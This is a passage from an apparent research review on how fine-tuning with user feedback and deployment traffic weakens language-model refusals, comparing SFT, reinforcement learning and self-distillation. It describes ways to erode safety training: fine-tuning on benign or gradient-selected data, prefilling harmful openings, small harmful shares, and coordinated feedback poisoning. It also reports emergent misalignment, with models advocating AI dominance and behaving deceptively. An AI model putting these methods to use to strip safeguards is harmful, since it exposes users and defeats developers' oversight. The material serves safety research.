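Suppose users wrongly mark down 70% of the correct refusals of some kind and never approve a bad one. Then μ is 0.7 and ν is 0. The method counts each disapproval as 0 and each approval as 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Since 30% of the reactions are approvals, the average is 1, the right label for a good reply. Pan and colleagues report that their method beat other ways of handling noisy labels and led to better language models after reinforcement learning. It works only if μ and ν sum to less than 1 and the estimates are accurate. For refusals, accurate estimates require enough refusals among the trustworthy labels. A developer who collects those labels only from ordinary traffic, where fewer than 3% of replies are refusals, may have very few.

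All of these methods work best when users make errors independently, and people who coordinate their feedback can poison a model. Removing every hostile message and mistaken rating would not guarantee that the remaining data were safe to train on, because fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can also weaken refusals.

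## How harmless tasks weaken safety behaviour

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were the first to show clearly that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two models that already had extensive safety training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful compliance.

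| Model and training data | Before | After one pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2, questions about images | 0% | 18.8% |

Refusals concerning malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others in every case the researchers present, so an average can hide a large drop in one category. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety behaviour further.

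"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" also reports fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten conversations in which the model took on an obedient persona and carried out innocent requests. The conversations contained no harmful text, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. After ten passes over them, the model complied with 87.3% of the harmful test instructions.

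### What later work confirmed and revised

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment on two small open models and saved 150 versions along the way. Harmful compliance rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the rise depended partly on the random seed. With the same data and settings, one model's harmful compliance could end at 73% or 82%. A difference of a few points between two protective methods is therefore weak evidence that one works better, unless the runs were repeated with different seeds.

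Newer models have not proved more robust. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, five passes over 100 random Alpaca examples raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B. Extra safety training beforehand didn't reliably help. After training on 256 refusals, Llama complied with none of the harmful requests, but training on the same 100 harmless examples then raised its rate to 85.7%, higher than without the extra safety training. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports rates of up to 87% in models that take spoken input, after training on selected harmless recordings.

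In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss of safety behaviour is often avoidable because it results from poor optimization choices. Choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps more carefully cut unsafe replies from 16% to about 5%, but did not eliminate them. The 100-example experiment on Llama fits their argument, because it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by nearly 14 points. A hundred everyday instructions shouldn't damage general knowledge that much, so the training settings probably exaggerated the harm to refusals as well. Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the text models in these experiments have 8 billion weights or fewer, so the percentages may not carry over to the largest systems.

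### Refusal in the first few words

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Safety training can make a model much less likely to comply with harmful requests just by lowering the chance that it begins a harmful answer. For example, training might cut that chance to 0.1% but leave a 90% chance that the model continues a harmful answer once it has begun. The model then complies 0.09% of the time and looks very safe. If later training on friendly, direct answers raises the chance of a harmful opening to 30%, the model complies 27% of the time, even though the chance of continuing is still 90%.

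*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives good evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, complied with 68.6% of the instructions, but with only 2.1% when the researchers forced it to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer to the safety-trained model, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. On harmful text, the KL divergence between the two versions was also much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

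They then fine-tuned with a penalty that held the first five tokens close to the reference model and barely constrained the rest. If the explanation is right, this should preserve most refusals, and it did for Llama-2 when the training data was dialogue summaries. Ordinary training raised harmful compliance from 1.5% to 23.4%, while training with the penalty raised it only to 3.2% and produced summaries that scored almost as well (50.1, against 51.7 with ordinary training). The trade-off was worse on school mathematics, where the penalty lowered harmful compliance from 3.3% to 2.0% but reduced accuracy by 4.3 points. The other model they tried, Gemma, hardly lost any safety under ordinary training, so its results are not evidence for or against the explanation.

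Other findings suggest that models can still detect harm when they fail to refuse, so the claim should be limited to their behaviour. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm becomes clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the signal for refusal survived harmless fine-tuning, but the signal for compliance became stronger than it. Copying the original model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model at the first position of the reply restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing.

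Forcing the damaged models to begin "I'm sorry" gave mixed results. Harmful compliance fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in a Llama whose extra safety training included 10,000 refusals, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256. How far refusal extends into a reply also seems to depend on how the developer taught it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the safety examples in a staged order strengthened the suppression of unsafe text 2.7-fold between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply.

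### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

The first-words account says little about which data are dangerous. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for harmless examples that push the weights the way a harmful example would. They began with ten harmful requests, each paired once with a harmful answer and once with a safe one, and averaged the gradients of each set. They then scored every harmless example z:

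score(z) = g(z) · g_harmful − g(z) · g_safe

Here g is a normalized gradient, computed over the first ten tokens of the answer because those proved most informative. A high score means a training step on z should make harmful answers more likely and safe ones less likely.

The ranking worked well on Llama-2. Training on the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples gave a harmful-compliance rate of 66.5%, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples and 3.8% for the 100 lowest-scoring. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave a similar rate, 65.8%. Many of the highest-scoring examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics problems, which no content filter would remove.

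However, resemblance to harmful examples was not enough to identify the most damaging data. When He and colleagues dropped the second term and ranked Alpaca examples by g_harmful alone, the lowest-ranked examples did slightly more damage than the highest-ranked (53.1% against 46.6%).

*When Safety Routing Breaks* used the same kind of ranking to compare conflicting and random examples on Llama-3.1. The 100 least conflicting examples still produced rates of 52.7% to 54.6%, depending on the model's earlier safety training, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. Selection reduced the damage in each case but left most of it. A second ranking method did no better, and in one of three comparisons its "safest" examples were worse than random ones.

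The two studies used the same number of examples, learning rate, batch size and number of passes, yet random Alpaca data gave 13% in one and 63% or more in the other. The models, test prompts and judges all differed, so the cause is hard to isolate. But where a random sample already removes most refusals, the choice of examples can't explain much of the loss.

### A learned tendency to comply

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model learns to replace refusal with compliance when it refuses a harmless request but the training answer is helpful. Training on harmful answers teaches the same replacement. Training on harmless requests could therefore weaken safety if the model also starts complying with harmful ones.

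In these experiments, compliance spread from harmless training prompts to harmful requests only when the model initially refused most of the harmless prompts and had no superficial cue to tell them apart from others. The model initially refused 91% of the prompts in one dataset and 94% in another. After training on the first, it complied with 69% of harmful test requests. After training on the second, it complied with only 5%, because a simple cue marked the prompts where compliance was wanted. With no cue but an initial refusal rate of only 33%, harmful compliance reached 11%. Across nine datasets, the initial refusal rate alone hardly predicted harmful compliance. Each figure comes from a single run, and the test counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance, so only the large differences deserve much weight.

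A developer who trains on user feedback will get complaints about mistaken refusals, and the obvious remedy is to train on helpful answers to the refused requests. These requests vary widely and have no common marker, so they may come close to meeting both conditions. If they do, correcting over-refusal is one of the riskier uses of harmless data. But ordinary traffic contains few refusals of any kind, so the explanation doesn't easily account for the damage from training on 100 random Alpaca examples, nearly all of which a model would answer anyway.

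Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself. Training on these versions weakened safety far less, and one pass over the Dolly version even made the model slightly safer. Since the questions were the same, the harm must have come from answers unlike those the model would have given, which may be what the three accounts have in common.

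### Which harmless samples did most damage

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, used this difference to choose training data. They calculated the length of each example's gradient at the reference model's weights and ignored its direction. A long gradient means that training on the example would change the model a lot, usually because the model assigned a low probability to the given answer.

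Researchers sorted Dolly's 15,000 examples by gradient length and trained models on different fifths of the data. Qwen2.5-7B's harmful-compliance rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the fifth with the longest gradients, to 12.7% after training on a random fifth, and to 5.8% after training on the fifth closest to the median length. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 3.2% to 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9%, respectively.

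Many of the most damaging examples asked the model to classify something or to answer a question from a given passage. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the middle group and 201.7 among the examples with the smallest gradients. The models tend to write at length, so a bare "Yes" or a single name differs sharply from their usual output, even when it is harmless. The short answers also fit the first-words explanation. Five opening tokens make up 43% of an 11.5-token answer and about 2% of a 200-token one, so training on very short answers concentrates the updates on the part of the reply where refusal begins.

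When looking for harmless examples that weaken safety, He and colleagues found lists and mathematics, while Bach and colleagues found one-word answers. The results differ because the methods do. He and colleagues noticed that raw gradients favoured short texts and rescaled them to correct for this, whereas Bach and colleagues relied entirely on the gradient's raw length. A developer who adopts one of these filters will probably miss much of what the other would catch.

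In their main test, Bach and colleagues trained three models on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Within each batch, they discarded examples with unusually high or low loss, then kept the 20% of the batch whose gradients were closest to the median. The table shows the harmful-compliance rate followed by the average task score, both averaged over the training stages.

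| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7% / 59.1 | 44.2% / 46.5 | 16.6% / 54.2 |
| Random selection | 31.1% / 58.9 | 31.9% / 46.8 | 11.8% / 55.0 |
| Nearest the median | 10.2% / 60.9 | 18.3% / 46.4 | 6.0% / 58.1 |
| Shortest gradients | 8.4% / 60.1 | 13.3% / 44.5 | 3.0% / 56.3 |

Dropping the long-gradient examples lowered Llama's task performance by only a tenth of a point compared with training on everything, and it improved both Qwen models, partly because they forgot less of the earlier tasks. Choosing the shortest gradients protected refusals even better, but task performance was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with the median group. Selecting examples this way increased compute by 51%. Capping the length of every gradient, a more familiar remedy that takes less compute, left Qwen2.5 at 31.2%, so limiting the size of each step does not replace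 choosing the examples.

Using a filter against surprising answers on live traffic calls for caution. Harmful-compliance rates varied a great deal between stages, and Llama's rate of 18.3% is hardly safe. The filter may also remove training examples that the developer wants. If a model currently complies with a new kind of harmful request, a correct refusal is a surprising answer with a large gradient, so the filter could discard it.

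### Adding a small share of harmful data

Unfiltered traffic will also contain some harmful answers. When a model is trained only on such answers, a very small number can weaken its safety behaviour. Qi, Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-compliance rate from 1.8% to 88.8% with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. With 100 examples, the rate reached 91.8%. Llama-2's rate reached 50.0% after ten examples and 80.3% after 50.

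Adding refusals to the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate steeply at first, then levelled off. Ten refusals reduced it from 91.8% to 72.1%, and 50 reduced it to 26.4%. With 100 refusals it was still 23.0%, more than ten times the rate before fine-tuning. The effect also levelled off with harmless Alpaca data, where 250 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8% and 1,000 did no better.

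Training on bad answers in one narrow field can also make a model behave badly in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original result, which *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) summarizes, versions of GPT-4 learned to write insecure code without warning the user. In reply to unrelated prompts, they later advocated the dominance of AI over people, gave unsafe advice and behaved deceptively. This differs from ordinary erosion of refusals, since harmless versions of the same datasets do not produce comparable misalignment, according to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026).

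*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study by OpenAI, found that the degree of misalignment in GPT-4o depended on the fraction of incorrect answers in the training data. It also found that after training on insecure code, further training on just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment, at least on the test questions.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and all the others were normal. The researchers trained each model on three versions of the data, with poisonous recipes making up 10%, 20% or 30% of the total. The harmless majority suppressed open misbehaviour on general questions. But when the questions contained cues related to the poisonous recipes, the models gave misaligned answers, and did so more often as the poisonous share grew. A developer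 who tested only with general questions could wrongly conclude that mixing in harmless data had solved the problem.

Mixing in unrelated conversation is even less effective at reducing misalignment. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) combined bad financial, medical and sports advice with ordinary chat, and the misalignment persisted, though it was slightly reduced in some cases. The subject of the bad advice affected misalignment far more than the mixing did.

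The percentage of bad examples in the training data is also a crude measure of their effect, because some do more harm than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, training on one selected 5% of the bad data produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while training on a different 5% did so only 20% of the time. Traffic from two different months could therefore have quite different effects, even with the same harmful share.

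None of these experiments matches a typical deployment update. Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 conversations, and 0.3% of them contain harmful answers. That is 300 harmful examples, thirty times the number that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety behaviour, but they are mixed with more than 300 times as many other conversations. The mixed experiments go no lower than 10% harmful data, so any estimate for 0.3% would be a guess. It would be safer for the developer to remove the harmful answers it can identify and treat the rest as a risk of unknown size.

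### What safety training costs

Interference also runs from safety to skill. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the names safety tax and alignment tax for the general performance a model loses through safety training. The survey credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study, in which reinforcement learning from human feedback weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, *SAVeR²* (2026) gives an exact definition. If J(θ₀) is reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) is performance afterwards, then

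safety tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ)

whenever this difference is positive, and zero otherwise.

In *Safety Tax* (2025), each stage of training undid part of the one before. Reasoning training weakened two models' refusals. Training them on a set of direct refusals then restored safety but lowered their accuracy by 15.2 and 14.6 points. An alternative dataset, whose safe answers included reasoning, lowered accuracy less but also restored less safety.

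Much of the tax seems to come from the form of the safety data. Developers often take safe answers from a different model, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether this mismatch reduces reasoning ability by rewriting existing safety examples to resemble what the target model would write. Compared with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, average reasoning accuracy improved by 30.2% for one dataset and 21.2% for another, with safety maintained. Reasoning loss also grew with the distance between the data and the model's own output. Fraser and colleagues' experiment with self-written answers found a similar effect on safety, with unfamiliar helpful answers weakening refusal.

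In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals after harmless fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though one model lost 10.6 points on a set of yes/no questions. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that developers can improve safety or capability only so far without hurting the other, and that the limits depend on how similar the two kinds of data are and how far their contexts overlap. Such limits are compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that better settings avoid much of the damage, because common practice can fall well short of them.

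### Why the trade-off needs three measures

A developer can compare an updated model with the reference model on its harmful-compliance rate, its over-refusal rate, and its skill at the tasks people use it for. The update is a clear improvement if at least one of these gets better and none gets worse. If some get better and others get worse, the developer has to decide whether the gains outweigh the losses.

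Most of the experiments above measure harmful compliance alongside task skill. The usual skill tests, such as mathematics and multiple-choice questions, give a model little reason to refuse, so they give almost no information about how it would respond to a nurse who asks about lethal doses or a novelist who needs a convincing murder. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), harmless training data in nine languages pushed some models towards exaggerated compliance and others towards exaggerated refusal, and general capability scores did not track either shift.

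An evaluation that doesn't measure skill would miss the safety tax, since a model can sort harmful from harmless requests perfectly and still have become worse at reasoning. It would be even worse to leave out harmful compliance. When Llama-2 learned to summarize dialogues, its summary score rose from 25.5 to 51.7, and only the harmful test prompts revealed that its safety behaviour had weakened.

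Over-refusal also helps to diagnose what went wrong. Imagine that a model gives each request a harmfulness score and refuses above a threshold. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, both with a normal spread of 1, and the threshold is 1.5. The model then wrongly fulfils 6.7% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 6.7% of harmless ones. Two quite different updates could raise harmful compliance to 15.9%:

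| | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Over-refusal once harmful compliance is back at 6.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rises to 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Average score of harmful requests falls to 2.5 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 15.9% |

In the first case, the model has become more willing to comply but still recognizes harm as well as before, so moving the threshold back repairs it completely. In the second, the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so the developer can restore the old rate of compliance with harmful requests only by making the model refuse many more harmless ones.

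*When Safety Routing Breaks* found that a refusal signal survived harmless fine-tuning, which suggests that such fine-tuning often causes the first kind of damage. In the same study, training on 100 harmless examples raised harmful compliance, and training on ten safety examples then returned it to 0%. This may not be a full repair, because the researchers checked for side effects with tests of knowledge and reading, which a model could pass even if it had started refusing awkward but legitimate questions.

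## Choosing the training signal: imitation, reinforcement learning or self-distillation

Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened refusals far less when the model had written the training answers itself. A developer who trains on deployment traffic therefore has to choose where the answers come from, as well as which conversations to keep. The model can imitate recorded answers, or write its own and learn from a score. It can also compare its answer with the one it would have given if it had known how the user would react.

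### Three losses for the same conversation

Let y_i be the i-th token of a reply, and let h_i be everything before it, meaning the conversation so far and the earlier tokens of the reply. The model gives that token the probability π(y_i | h_i). For SFT on a recorded reply,

loss = −Σ log π(y_i | h_i)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Lowering this loss makes the recorded reply more likely, whoever wrote it and whatever the user thought of it.

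In reinforcement learning, the current model writes the reply, and the loss becomes

loss = −A × Σ log π(y_i | h_i)

Here A is the advantage, the reply's reward minus the average reward for replies to the same prompt. Training makes replies that score above average more likely and the others less likely. GRPO, which most of the experiments below use, has the model write a group of replies to each prompt and uses the group's mean reward as the average. Live users normally see a single reply, so a developer who trains on their traffic has to estimate the average another way.

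Self-distillation uses the user's next message, o, in place of a score. The developer shows the model this message and looks at how its probabilities for each token of the original reply change:

loss = Σ KL( π(· | h_i) ‖ π(· | h_i, o) )

The dot stands for all the tokens that could come next. The second set of probabilities stays fixed during the update, so training moves the model's ordinary behaviour towards its behaviour with hindsight.

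Suppose a model writes ten lines of code and the user says that the seventh crashes on empty input. SFT on the logged code makes all ten lines more likely, including the faulty one. Reinforcement learning with a low reward makes all ten less likely, and it takes many responses to separate the bad line from the nine good ones. Self-distillation can lower the probability of the seventh line alone if the model interprets the complaint correctly.

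### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5, an open model with 3 billion weights. The new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT answers came from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. The researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best combinations of new and old skills each method reached.

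Scores on six older benchmarks stayed almost level when the model learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but fell when it learned through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss on other tasks. A robot-control model showed the same pattern when researchers trained it to pick up a can and tested it on opening and closing drawers.

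To find out what determines how much a model forgets, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy experiment that they could run hundreds of times. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothes and, separately, to tell even digits from odd ones. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer, so the network could be perfectly accurate with many different sets of output probabilities. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes.

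The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and updated networks, measured on the new task. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved had R² values of 0.34 to 0.58, and measures of change in the network's internal activity had values of 0.52 to 0.55. In the language models, the KL curve had an R² of 0.71. If this relation holds generally, a developer could estimate the damage from an update without listing every old skill that might suffer.

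In the toy problem, Shenfeld and colleagues could also test the training algorithm separately from the answers it teaches. They calculated the perfectly accurate set of labels closest to the network's original probabilities. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, SFT on answers from a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of old and new skills. Imitation therefore does not have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. It did so in the main experiments because the answers were far from what the model would have written.

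A made-up example shows why reinforcement learning keeps a model close to the original. Suppose a model solves a problem by method P 60% of the time, solves it by method Q 10% of the time, and gets it wrong 30% of the time. If it learns to reproduce only its correct answers, it will use P 86% of the time and Q 14% of the time. If it is instead trained by SFT on a textbook that always uses Q, it will use Q every time. Both updated models are always right, but the KL divergence from the original, averaged over the updated model's answers, is log(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36 in the first case and log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3 in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the accurate solution with the smallest such divergence. The theorem does not strictly cover neural networks, but it describes the bias the researchers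 observed.

Reinforcement learning forgot less than SFT because it trained on-policy, not because it also learned from failed answers, which SFT never sees. On the chemistry task, a version of reinforcement learning that ignored failures preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, while a method that learned from fixed examples of both good and bad answers forgot about as much as SFT.

Shenfeld and colleagues repeated SFT on the chemistry task with Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started from higher scores, but learning new skills still degraded their old ones in much the same way. The study leaves open whether the KL relation holds for the largest systems and why it exists.

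### A less regular relation between KL and forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion about on-policy data but found KL a weaker guide. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. For SFT, they used only correct answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The table shows the gain on the new task, then the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

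| Model and method | Instructions | Knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT taught instruction following better than reinforcement learning did, but its side effects could be extreme. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to everyday requests with those of GPT-4, the original Llama won 41.6% of the time. It won 0% after SFT on Countdown and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzle. Lowering the SFT learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then scored lower on the new task, even with more passes over the data.

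It also mattered how recently the model had generated the answers it trained on. When Chen and colleagues sampled answers once from the original model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes, the model still forgot a lot. When they had the current model write new answers at the start of each pass, it forgot little or nothing and learned the new task about as well as with ordinary SFT. This is encouraging for developers who cannot run full reinforcement learning, and it fits Cursor's decision to retrain Composer every few hours. Logs from a much older version may do little to prevent forgetting, even though they contain the model's own answers.

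Across all their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. This gives an R² of 0.27, well below the 0.71 reported by Shenfeld and colleagues, who fitted a curve rather than a straight line. Reinforcement learning produced the smallest divergences and the least forgetting, but among the SFT runs, lower divergence sometimes came with more forgetting. When Llama-3.2-1B trained on general knowledge, using its own earlier answers led to a lower divergence than using the larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4), but a larger loss on other tasks (34.6 points against 28.9). KL divergence is therefore better for distinguishing methods that cause little forgetting from those that cause a lot than for ranking methods within the second group.

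Adding an explicit KL penalty to GRPO made little difference in most of these experiments; the exception was Llama models trained to follow instructions. The protection against forgetting came mainly from training on the model's own answers, but it has limits. Chen and colleagues ran a simulation in which the model had two simple bell curves, one for old knowledge and another that could move towards the new task. The on-policy objective left the old curve almost intact, but when they placed the new task further away, the model began to forget under this objective too.

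### Smaller updates and fewer conflicts

In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different tasks and measured the norm of each update, which is the straight-line distance the weights moved. They included rejection fine-tuning, in which the model samples answers and imitates only the successful ones.

| Training method | Mathematics | Code | Following instructions |
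|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.50 | 7.75 | 4.83 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 2.36 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

On mathematics, supervised fine-tuning moved the weights about eight times as far as reinforcement learning did and scored slightly lower (61.9 against 64.6). Under Störk's formula, forgetting of a fully learned task grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so supervised fine-tuning would cause about 70 times as much forgetting if both methods moved the weights in the same direction.

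Part of the difference comes from the advantage, which is an answer's reward minus the average reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average size of the advantage is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.095 when it succeeds 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore gives a task less weight as the model masters it. SFT gives every example the same weight throughout training, although its gradients also shrink as the model comes to fit the answers.

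To measure conflict between tasks, Ren and colleagues multiplied the two tasks' updates weight by weight and kept only the negative products, which occur where the tasks pushed the same weight in opposite directions. The total grew much more slowly under reinforcement learning. They then merged pairs of models by combining their weights. With one of the better merging methods, SFT models lost 19% of their performance on average and models trained by reinforcement learning lost 7.1%. The largest loss was on logical puzzles, at 24% even after reinforcement learning.

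The distance the weights move doesn't fully explain these results. In the toy problem of *RL's Razor*, that distance predicted forgetting poorly. Ren and colleagues also found that moving a model's weights a given distance in a random direction barely affected it, while moving an SFT model's weights just as far towards another task's weights did noticeable harm. Merging also differs from deployment training, where a single model learns all the tasks at once and each update can respond to the damage from the last. The merging experiment is good evidence that SFT updates conflict more often, but it does not measure how much interference a developer would see on mixed traffic.

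All these comparisons used tasks where a program can check the answer, such as a sum, and set the reward accordingly. Few deployment conversations can be checked this way, and users' reactions are a much less reliable substitute. If the reward is faulty, reinforcement learning may preserve unrelated skills and still teach the model the wrong behaviour very efficiently.

### Learning from the user's next message

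*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) to train a model on users' follow-up messages without first turning them into scores. The method relies on models often being able to correct themselves after a user complains.

In its live form, the model first answers as usual and the user responds. The developer then adds the response to the original prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. The same model reads this longer prompt and scores the reply it has already given, token by token, without writing a new one. Each token receives its own advantage:

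A_i = log π(y_i | h_i, o) − log π(y_i | h_i)

Training lowers the probability of tokens that hindsight makes less likely, where A_i is negative, and raises the probability of tokens that hindsight makes more likely. On average, this update matches the one from the KL loss above.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they had asked for one word. With invented probabilities, the calculation could look like this:

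| Token | Probability at first | Probability with hindsight | A_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 90% | 95% | +0.05 |
| comma | 60% | 5% | −2.48 |
| water | 80% | 60% | −0.29 |

Almost all of the correction falls on the comma, where the model continued when it should have stopped. A single bad score for the whole reply would also have made "YES" less likely, even though it was a good answer.

Many follow-ups are unrelated to the previous reply, and the method handles these quite well. If a user asks for an email and then for 27 times 4, the second request hardly changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so A_i stays close to zero and the model learns almost nothing. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues sometimes saw small positive values after a change of subject.

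### Curated, unfiltered and imitated conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues ran their main experiments on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset containing about 3% of WildChat's conversations, chosen because they show signs of feedback. As a check, they also trained on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat. Each set gave about 50,000 exchanges. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.

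| Test | Before training | Curated conversations | Unfiltered conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (everyday requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, mathematics and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Every score rose with curated data, but with unfiltered data the gains on the first two tests roughly halved, and mathematics and code fell slightly below the starting point. These differences are small, but they are the most direct evidence here on unfiltered traffic, and they suggest that such traffic can improve a model a little without seriously harming its skills. The smaller Qwen3-4B showed some interference even with curated data. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 37.9 to 46.1, while its score for mathematics and code fell from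 9.0 to 7.8.

SFT on the answers recorded in WildFeedback was far worse, cutting Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, its instruction-following score from 81.9 to 73.2 and its knowledge score from 58.1 to 51.2. The comparison puts SFT at a disadvantage, because the recorded answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, some were weaker than Qwen3-4B's own, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A developer's logs would contain answers from its own model, so imitating them should do less damage. The model would also have less to learn from them. Xu and colleagues found that training BlenderBot on all of its own replies barely improved it.

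The WildChat experiments were not on-policy because other models had written the answers. They tested an approximation of SDPO, which may do better or worse on a developer's own fresh traffic. The on-policy experiments used simulated users. In one, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in turn, such as avoiding emojis and cutting empty praise, without losing the earlier ones. In another, Qwen3-4B adapted to a user who liked short, casual explanations. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time.

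None of these experiments tested for safety problems such as harmful compliance or over-refusal. Their benchmarks cover chat, instruction following, reasoning and knowledge, including a test of common misconceptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals", and that users could exploit it to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over time.

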